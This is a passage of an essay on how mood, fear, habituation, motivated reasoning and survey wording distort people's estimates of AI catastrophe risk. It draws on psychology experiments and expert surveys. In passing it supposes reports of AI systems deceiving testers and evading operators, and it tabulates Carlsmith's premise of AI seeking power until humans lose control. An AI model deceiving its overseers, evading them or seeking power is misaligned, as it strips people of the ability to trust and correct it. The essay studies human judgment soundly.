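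The same arithmetic applies when a new AI capability arrives without a disaster. If a person had put the chance of catastrophe from that generation of models at 2%, its safe arrival should hardly change her estimate for the next, but if she had put it at 90%, it is strong evidence that her estimate was too high. Alexander adds that the danger grows with each step, as it does with each larger dose of a drug, because at some level of ability AI must become able to break into important systems or help terrorists. But AI that could do such things need not cause a catastrophe. If precautions improve as quickly as the models do, the risk at each step may stay level or fall, and a long run of harmless new capabilities would then be better evidence of safety than the drug comparison suggests.

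## Vividness, mood and fear

A person can do this arithmetic correctly and still change her estimate because of a feeling. She may be in a low mood after a bad night, afraid of AI, or angry with the companies that build it. Or she may have just used an AI system that does something she had only read about, which makes an abstract danger seem real.

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, distinguish incidental feelings, which should have no bearing on the judgement at hand, from integral ones, which are relevant to it. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, draw a similar distinction between moods and emotions, noting that people are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. People usually know what an emotion is about, but they seldom attend to the cause of a mood, so they easily mistake the mood for a reaction to whatever they are thinking about. Schwarz and Clore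 suspect that anger distorts unrelated judgements most once it has faded into irritation that the person no longer connects with its cause.

The experiments on these influences concern accidents, disease, terrorism and people's satisfaction with their own lives. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes people's mood and then measures their P(doom), so applying the results to AI is an inference from how people judge other things.

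### Moods unrelated to the risk

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories meant to sadden or cheer them, then asked how many people die each year from various causes. Lerner and Keltner report that those who read the sad stories gave higher numbers. The subject of the story hardly mattered. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of deaths from natural disasters as much as from homicide, although it contained no information about natural disasters.

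This result suggests a way to check why a person's P(doom) has risen. She can also re-estimate a few unrelated dangers, such as a large asteroid impact. If those estimates have risen too, her mood is a more likely cause than anything she has learned about AI.

Schwarz and Clore proposed that people judge many things by asking themselves how they feel about them, and take their current mood as the answer. If so, a mood should lose its influence once people attribute it to something irrelevant. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), they asked 61 students to describe a happy or sad event in detail, then rate how satisfied they were with their lives. The students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, and the experimenters told some of them that it made people tense and depressed. Recalling a sad event lowered students' ratings, but much less if they could blame the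 room for how they felt. The sad memory was equally fresh in both cases, so the feeling had lowered the ratings, not the memory itself. After happy memories, an explanation for the mood made no such difference.

In their second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town asked 84 people, on sunny or rainy days, how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked, as an aside, about the weather.

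The weather result has not held up. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, reports that weather had practically no effect on life satisfaction in 90,000 Australian observations or in a sample of a million Americans. The original effect was also implausibly large. At 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it was larger than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse, which is about 1.5. Simonsohn adds that this does not refute the theory that people use their moods as information. The large surveys did not measure mood, and weather may do little to change it.

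A bad mood does not always make people judge things more harshly. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of experiments on mood and judgement, describes one in which people spent time in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room rated their lives lower but their own housing higher, presumably because it looked good by comparison. Similarly, someone who has just read about a nuclear near-miss might find AI less alarming than usual. Sometimes there is no clear effect at all. *On the priming of risk preferences*, by Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, reports a series of experiments with over 1,900 participants in which reminding people of good or bad experiences did not systematically change their willingness to take risks. Willingness to take a risk is different from an estimate of its probability, but the result is a reason not to assume that every passing feeling affects every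 judgement.

There is also some evidence from daily life. Researchers prompted students by mobile phone at thirty random moments in their working hours, asking each time about their feelings and about a risk. The students' feelings explained part of the variation in how risky things seemed that their judgments of the harm's severity and likelihood did not. When the students reassessed six of the risks after the experiment, they rated them lower than they had at the time. A similar design would suit P(doom) because it compares the same person's answers on different days.

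### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner argued that fear makes people perceive more risk and anger makes them perceive less, so not all unpleasant feelings affect judgment as a low mood does. Fear arises when people are unsure what will happen and feel that circumstances are in control. Anger arises when they are sure what happened, blame someone for it and think that people could have prevented it. Lerner and Keltner proposed that each emotion leads people to see later, unrelated events the way they saw the situation that caused it. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they reported the predicted difference in perceived risk both in people prone to these emotions and in people whom they had made afraid or angry. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

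Jennifer Lerner, Baruch Fischhoff and their co-workers measured fear and anger in a representative sample of 973 Americans within weeks of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003) reports that two months after the attacks they asked the same people to write about what had made them most afraid, or most angry, and showed them news stories and pictures chosen to strengthen that emotion. The frightened group gave higher estimates of the risk of further attacks than the angry group did. Fear also raised people's estimates of their own chance of being hurt by causes unrelated to terrorism. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that men were less pessimistic than women, and that differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

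People in these surveys put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the coming year at 20% and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). In a representative sample, the average of people's own risks equals the average person's risk, so the two estimates contradict each other. Both were far too high. The angry participants gave lower estimates and so came closer to the truth, although their anger was not evidence about what terrorists were planning. An emotion can improve an estimate by luck, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the forecaster was responding to evidence.

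A large replication has since weakened the claim about anger. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four experiments from *Fear, anger, and risk* with 780 Americans. More fearful people were again more pessimistic. Angrier people were more optimistic about good events, such as winning an award, when the analysis controlled for fear and happiness. But they were more pessimistic about bad events, such as developing cancer or having an accident. AI catastrophe is a bad event, so we can't assume that anger lowers a person's estimate of it, and anger may well raise it.

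These results come from comparing people with different temperaments. In Lu and colleagues' study, fearfulness explained about 13% of the variation in how participants judged bad events. The experiments that made people afraid or angry address changes within one person, but the replication left them out. The evidence that a burst of fear raises a person's estimates therefore still comes largely from the original work, including the terrorism experiment.

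### Liking a technology and dreading it

A person's feelings about AI may affect their estimate of its risk even when those feelings have nothing to do with danger. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people judge a thing's risks partly by how much they like it, which they called the affect heuristic. People tend to call a technology useful and safe if they like it, and useless and dangerous if they don't. In the group's experiments, telling people only that a technology had large benefits made them think it less risky. Researchers who repeated this work with larger samples confirmed that people who see more benefit in a technology see less risk in it, but found that telling people the benefits were small did not make the risks seem larger.

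This shortcut is particularly unreliable for AI because the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. AI that can design medicines may also help someone design a poison. A programmer may lower her P(doom) because she enjoys using an AI model, and an illustrator may raise his because he lost work to one, but neither has learned anything about whether people will keep control of more advanced systems.

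The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues gave feelings a larger role in their "risk as feelings" account. They distinguished the emotions people expect an outcome to cause from those they feel while deciding. They argued that the emotions people feel while deciding often determine what they do, and depend much more on how vivid and near a danger is than on its probability. The account is more about behaviour than about stated probabilities. Someone can be more afraid of a risk she puts at 2% than of one she puts at 20%, so a colleague who has become visibly frightened of AI may not have changed her estimate.

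Some of the evidence for these ideas is weak. One well-known experiment indicated that people are more likely to choose an emotionally attractive prize over a duller one when the prize is uncertain than when it is guaranteed. The large Many Labs 2 project found a very small difference in the opposite direction, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

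### Surprise at what one already expected

Meeting an impressive AI system affects a person's mood and emotions as well as giving them information. Carlsmith has described his own experience of this in more detail than most. During his first years of work on AI risk, he accepted the arguments but did not feel worried. He could picture the flames and charred cities of a nuclear war, but he could not picture an AI catastrophe. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford how to imagine AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". At the time, he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong, because gut feelings can reflect problems that explicit reasoning misses.

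Carlsmith changed his mind about this because of the language models of early 2023. He had known for years that models improve steadily with more computing power and data, had no theory of why that would stop, and expected rapid progress. Yet when he tried one of the new models, it felt to him like the "real deal" and a "fire alarm". He had already reasoned that models like these would come, so their arrival gave him little new information. His surprise showed that his gut feeling had not reflected what he already knew. If so, his earlier calm had never been evidence that the danger was small.

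Carlsmith gives a second example, unrelated to catastrophe. A friend remarked to him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Some months later, a paper came out about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But he would already have thought it very likely that he would see something like this, so the picture should have made almost no difference. An acquaintance, Trevor Levin, suggested calling the skill of catching this mistake "noticing your non-confusion".

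Carlsmith trusts the close-up view because his future self will have seen more of AI, and because he thinks a person has to experience some facts to fully grasp them. For example, he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means, even if a journalist has the correct number of casualties in the war.

The comparison supports less than Carlsmith wants it to. The soldier understands better how terrible a death is, but the journalist still has the better number, and P(doom) is a number too. Seeing an AI system first-hand may teach a person how bad a catastrophe would be without showing how likely it is. Carlsmith could answer that with AI, understanding the danger vividly also helps in judging its likelihood. Whether people can control machines that outthink them depends on how capable those machines are, and someone for whom "superintelligence" is only a word may badly underestimate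 the difficulty. On this view, first-hand experience is most useful for judging capability and least useful for judging whether safety measures will work, since a conversation with a chatbot reveals little about those measures.

Closeness to a possible danger can also distort a person's estimate of it, as Carlsmith acknowledges with his example of someone who is afraid of flying. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it or remember a case of it, and a striking demonstration makes a danger easier to imagine without making it more probable. Carlsmith expects future AI systems to appear on screen as attractive, expressive people, and he warns against becoming much more confident that AI is sentient when that happens. Such faces would be weak evidence of sentience because we can already predict them, and because a company could put one on a system that feels nothing.

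### Getting used to it

First-hand experience can also make people calmer, and that calm needs as much scrutiny as fear does. Carlsmith notices that people sometimes react very little when AI does something they once expected to find frightening. "At the least, we get used to stuff fast", he writes, and he offers several possible reasons for the weak reaction. People may decide that whatever a machine can do was never real intelligence. The achievement may turn out to be weaker evidence than they had thought, as when computers learned to beat people at chess. Or they may have imagined it happening in a stranger world than their own, so when an AI system passes a hard test and their daily life stays the same, it doesn't feel like the thing they feared.

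Only the explanation about chess gives a good reason to worry less. The others describe habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated, and this would happen whether or not AI was dangerous. Habituation is hard to tell apart from learning, because a person who uses AI every day without coming to harm gains a little evidence of safety. How much she gains depends on how likely she had thought harm was, as with failed warnings.

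Suppose a woman puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%, and expects any catastrophe to come from systems much more advanced than today's. She thinks a quiet year was 98% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 99.5% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.985, so a quiet year should lower her estimate from 10% to 9.9%. If it falls to 3% instead, most of the drop comes from her getting used to AI. The quiet year would have been stronger evidence if she had expected smaller disasters along the way.

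Repeated bad news has a similar effect. The tenth report of an AI system deceiving its testers will frighten most readers less than the first did. This is partly reasonable, because a reader who has come to expect such reports learns less from another one. But she should still hold the higher estimate she reached after the earlier reports. If her estimate has fallen back to its old level as the reports kept coming, she has discarded the evidence as her fear faded.

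### Reasons not to look

Some feelings keep people from examining a danger at all, as fear of new moral duties once did with Gowers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, describes such obstacles more fully in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He understood the argument but carried on as before, "looking the other way". He believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he felt good about his work.

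When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio's first reaction was to look for its mistakes. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its errors. He had argued in his papers that reasoning would need new ingredients, but GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, apparently without a fundamental change in design. He came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust.

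He changed his mind partly because the models' abilities, which he had not expected, were new evidence about the pace of AI. He also began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent reliably controllable. This had been equally true in 2019, but he had since become more willing to consider it. He explains that researchers want to think of themselves as doing good and find it painful to suspect that their life's work may help to cause a disaster, so they brush the thought aside or look for comforting arguments.

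Bengio still had reasons to want the risk to be small. He often thought of his infant grandchild, and on some days he wished he could put the subject out of his mind. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. A conclusion that goes against a person's wishes deserves slightly more trust because wishful thinking cannot explain it, but other motives can. People who have warned of a danger in public may become attached to that view, and Bengio urges both sides, himself included, to look for the emotions behind their certainty.

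In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students used a paper strip to test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who believed it meant they were healthy. People in this position take bad news into account but require more evidence for it than for good news.

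Demanding more proof of bad news than of good can distort a series of estimates even if every single judgement seems careful. Take again the person at 20% whose next piece of evidence should multiply her odds by 4 or divide them by 4, with a 32% chance of pointing towards danger. She accepts good news in full, which takes her to 6%. She finds fault with bad news and treats it as half as strong, which takes her to 33% instead of 50%. Her estimate afterwards will average:

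32% × 33% + 68% × 6% = about 15%

Her estimate should stay at 20% on average, so her reluctance to accept bad news lowers it by about five points each time. Someone with the opposite habit, who accepts bad news in full and treats good news as half as strong as it is, would rise to about 24%.

Other people avoid the news. A genetic test can tell people with a family history of Huntington's disease whether they will develop this fatal brain disease, and most of them choose not to take it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in 2013 that people who had not taken the test were too optimistic about their chances, and made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not carry the gene. There can be good reasons for not wanting to know, but avoiding the news is no reason to lower an estimate. Under the average rule, a person who has learned nothing keeps the same estimate. Someone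 who feels better about AI after avoiding the arguments for a year has the same evidence as a year ago.

Motives seem to affect people's estimates mainly through which evidence they look for and how strictly they examine it. This helps in judging a revision, because an outsider can more easily ask someone what she has read than what she hoped to find. Research does not support the simpler idea that having a stake in an outcome directly changes how likely people think it is. A 2010 paper proposed that people with a stake become agitated and mistake the agitation for a sense that the outcome is probable, which would explain both undue hope and undue dread. According to FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, later researchers could not reproduce the result.

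### When a feeling is evidence

As with the security engineer's unease, a feeling is evidence only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For some feelings we can measure this. For example, a woman who tests AI models might have noted, for each of thirty models, whether it made her uneasy before she could say why. If five later proved to have a hidden fault, and she had been uneasy about two of those and one of the 25 sound models, her unease is 40% likely with a faulty model and 4% likely with a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 10. When the next model makes her uneasy, the chance that it has a fault rises from one in six to two in three.

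Her estimate of catastrophe should still move very little. If she puts the risk at 6% when this model has a hidden fault and 5% when it does not, her unease should raise her estimate from about 5.2% to 5.7%. Her instinct is reliable about faults because she has often learned whether it was right, but nobody has had that practice with AI catastrophe. If a colleague feels uneasy about every new model, that unease has a likelihood ratio of 1 even for faults, however strong it is.

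A feeling can also be a response to news the person has already taken into account. If a report of an AI system evading its operators has a likelihood ratio of 4, and she has multiplied her odds by 4, the dread she feels on rereading it is no reason to raise them further, because that would count the report twice.

Most people have no record of their past unease, but they can still look for causes unrelated to AI. The students who could blame the room for their low mood discounted it, and a person who notices that she is short of sleep can do the same before she gives an estimate. Medical News Today (2005) reported that Fischhoff recommended monitoring one's emotions and relying on records instead of memory when judging past decisions. Someone who writes down her mood beside each estimate can later check whether the two rise and fall together.

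By this test, neither Carlsmith's early calm nor his later alarm is much evidence of how dangerous AI is. He would have been calm in his first years even if the danger was great, because he had no picture of it. He would probably have been alarmed in 2023 even if the danger was small, because impressive chatbots would have appeared either way. But his alarm led him to re-examine what he already believed, and a feeling can be a good reason to do that even when it isn't evidence. Any change in his estimate then has to rest on what he found.

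## How wording and answer format change the number

A person can give a different number without learning or feeling anything new, because someone asked her a different question. If the new question is about a different event, both answers may be right. If it asks about the same event in different words or on a different answer scale, psychologists call any resulting change in her answer a framing effect. Anyone comparing two estimates has to rule out both explanations before looking for a change of mind.

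### Different definitions of catastrophe

In 2026, two expert panels seemed to disagree widely about AI risk over the next few years. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to weapons. For 18 of these risks, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no additional precautions. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

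The two panels were thinking of very different events. For MIT's panel, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. Financial damage alone can meet MIT's definition, and a $100 billion loss is plausible. In 2025 the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, most of which needed no AI.

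LEAP's experts also answered a question much closer to MIT's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurred, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, which is roughly fifty times their estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity. The result is rough, because medians don't multiply exactly and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. But it suggests that the two panels may disagree very little.

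The definition also affects how far apart two groups appear to be. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts in the XPT gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times as high for extinction.

"Existential risk" often covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including futures in which nobody dies. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* says this kind of wording warrants especially high estimates, because people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly. Someone who expects humanity to survive and do fairly well could still put existential risk defined this way above 50%.

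A single word can make a question conditional. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience about extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% if nobody restrains AI and 10% if governments do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will. Her answer to the Harvard question is 70%, but her overall estimate is 30% × 70% + 70% × 10% = 28%.

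### One survey, several wordings

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning people in the same group to different versions of a question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, conducted in the autumn of 2023. They showed each participant one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

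| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Disaster from uncontrollable AI is one kind of disaster from AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave a mean estimate 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. A similar gap appeared in the 2022 survey, though with only about 150 people per version. The narrower wording suggests how the disaster would happen, which can make it seem more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that professional forecasters thought a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations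 with the United States was more likely than a break for any reason.

The median doubled, which exaggerates how much the answers differed. Many people answer such questions with 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% passes half. That share was 51.4% for the version about control and as low as 41.2% for the others, so a shift of about a tenth of the respondents can double the median.

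When the wording stayed the same, the answers hardly changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers moved their forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the mean risk estimate went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general wording and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the wording about control. The 2022 samples were too small to rule out a real change of a few percentage points. But someone who compared the 2022 median on the general wording with the 2023 median on the control wording would have seen it double because of the wording, not because of ChatGPT.

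Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 people when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is arguably just a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys since 2016.

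Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note that the questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles to automation. Some may also have thought about when employers would replace workers, although they were asked to consider only whether machines could do the work.

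The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the participants gave the years by which they thought a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. But Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight, and even the longer estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So the shift looks real, at least for the group as a whole.

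### Questions about worry and policy

Some surveys about AI risk don't ask for a probability. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a commentary on the survey. Intelligibberish argues that asking people for the probability of a disaster chosen in advance steers them towards extreme outcomes.

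The open question has the opposite weakness, because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which she thinks almost certain. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more than half gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. The same person can hold both views, so the two surveys are compatible, and neither can show whether researchers' level of worry changed between them.

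Comparing two surveys of AI researchers can lead to a similar mistake. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced kind. The difference between these figures does not by itself show that the incidents of 2026 had alarmed the profession.

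Researchers may have changed their minds between 2023 and 2026, but these two figures can't establish it. The 2023 question asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. It offered five speeds from "much slower" to "much faster", with no option to stop. A researcher could also want companies to stop building the most powerful models while hoping for faster progress in medical AI, which would put her in the 2026 majority even if her views hadn't changed since 2023. Support for a slowdown also doesn't reveal a person's P(doom). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may think that is far too high to accept, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose a pause because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

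Polls of the public vary in the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently. If a newspaper quoted the lowest figure in spring and the highest in autumn, its readers would see a 22-point rise that might be entirely due to wording.

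### Percentages, odds and anchors

The largest known effect of answer format on estimates of extinction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work on the XPT. The institute asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

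| Median estimate by 2100 | In per cent | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

Changing the form was enough to make the estimates for AI differ by a factor of 600,000. A person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 600,000 to move from the lower estimate to the higher one by Bayes' rule, and AI news does not provide evidence that strong.

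The institute changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A cleaner test would show some people the lightning and newborn examples as percentages, and show others "1 in X" odds with more common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). Each format probably affects answers in its own way, because people are used to percentages for events like election wins, with chances between about 5% and 95%, and to odds for lotteries. Someone who thinks AI extinction is "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% on one form and one in a million on the other, and mean the same by both.

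These graduates probably had no settled number and built one from cues in the form, so it would be wrong to treat the smaller number as the true one. A person who really believed 1 in 30 million could give at most a 1 in 600,000 chance to ever reaching 2%, and few of the graduates can have been so sure that nothing they later learned would raise their estimate that far.

Experts may be less easily swayed, since many had already thought about AI risk. Grace and colleagues suspect that seeing examples would lower their own respondents' estimates somewhat, but probably not radically, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher answers. They did not test this. Even a tenfold reduction would turn a 5% chance of extinction into 0.5%.

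The examples probably worked partly as anchors, which are numbers that draw an estimate towards them even when they carry no information about it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Asking people whether the risk is more or less than Evan Hubinger's 10% also gives them an anchor. But an expert's estimate does carry some information, so moving towards it is not always a mistake.

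The options on a form can have a similar influence. LEAP offered panelists three scenarios for AI in 2030, and even in the one it called "slow", AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. A panelist who expected much less had no lower scenario to choose. Calling this scenario "slow" may also have persuaded some panelists that faster progress was normal.

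Rounding distorts a record in smaller ways. A woman whose estimate rises steadily from 6% to 9% over two years may report 5% for the first year and 10% for the second, and so appear to have doubled it overnight. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, a move from 0.4% to 0.6% becomes a move from 0 to 1%, which looks like a change from impossible to possible. An answer of 50% may not be a probability, because some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999. If such a person later studies the subject and says 10%, that is her first estimate, and it would be misleading to report a fall of 40 points.

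### Unpacking an event into cases

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation for many effects of this kind, which they called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, its support, and people compare the support for one description with the support for its alternative:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

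When a question splits an event into specific cases, people recall evidence they would otherwise have overlooked, so the total probability they give the event tends to rise. Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

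Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "no AI catastrophe" has 19, which gives a P(doom) of 5%. A questionnaire then unpacks the catastrophe into engineered pandemics, loss of control, war between AI-run armies and anything else. If these have supports of 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 2, and her estimate rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, though she has received no new evidence. She may still be right to raise her estimate if the list reminded her of a real danger, but a list of ways people might prevent a catastrophe could have lowered it. A fair questionnaire would therefore unpack both sides.

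Answer format seems to have changed the estimates in Grace and colleagues' survey. One question asked participants to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist, and to divide 100% among possible long-run impacts, from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received 9% on average. This should have been higher than the 14 to 19% from the questions on extinction or disempowerment, because the outcome is at least as broad and the question assumes the technology that would make it possible. Nearly all the same people answered both kinds of question. The obvious difference is that this one also listed good outcomes and asked people to divide the 100% among all of them.

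Unpacking may also have raised the MIT panel's figures, since its members judged 24 risks one at a time. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, because a cyberattack might also count as a dangerous capability or the result of reckless competition, so the answers imply a total somewhere between 10% and 85%. An expert who finds 85% absurd has a reason to reconsider the separate estimates.

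### Multiplying many steps

Breaking an argument into steps that must all hold tends to lower the estimate. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith arrived at a 5% risk by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans and acts on its own | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
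| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of it seeks power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is very sensitive to how optimistic or pessimistic a person feels when answering. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the product of all six from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Someone who feels slightly gloomier than usual about every question could therefore more than double her estimate without any single answer looking unreasonable.

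A writer can misuse such chains to make almost anything look improbable by adding enough stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplied to an overall chance of about 2%, and Trump won. Yudkowsky argues that people don't fully imagine the earlier stages having come true when they estimate the later ones. If Trump had got through five stages, he would have been a formidable candidate, with much better than even odds at the sixth. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 98%, and that they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

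The reply is that multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one is right given the earlier steps, and Carlsmith did define his that way. Judging the argument as a whole is also risky, because a detailed story sounds more probable than it is, as the forecasters' answers about Poland showed. Breaking the argument into steps also lets two people find out where they disagree. If one puts the third premise at 40% and the other at 90%, they can discuss how hard AI safety is instead of just comparing their P(doom)s.

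Yudkowsky's objection is therefore best used to check the inputs. One way is to merge steps and see whether the answer is still believable. Carlsmith in effect did this when he divided his 5% by 65%, which gives a single probability for the last five premises, and found the result too low to believe. The chain covers only catastrophes in which every premise holds, so any risk from people misusing AI has to be added. If someone's estimate rises after she replaces a six-step method with an overall judgement, the change of method may account for the whole rise.

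### Numbers that change in the retelling

A person's answer can stay the same but appear to mean something different when other people report it. *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But LEAP had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

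A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, two panelists might both answer 25% when asked what share of the panel will call progress rapid. One thinks there is a one in four chance of progress so dramatic that every member will call it rapid. The other is sure that progress will be middling and that a quarter of the members will call it rapid anyway, so only the first thinks the world might be transformed.

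Readers on an online forum pointed out the problem in November 2025, and by early December the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A co-author of the report defended the format because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective answer. But the 23% cannot be used as the experts' own probability of rapid progress. It is close to the 25% implied by LEAP's later risk forecasts for 2050, but that may be a coincidence. If LEAP now asked for a plain probability and the average answer was 40%, the rise would not show that anyone had come to think rapid progress more likely.

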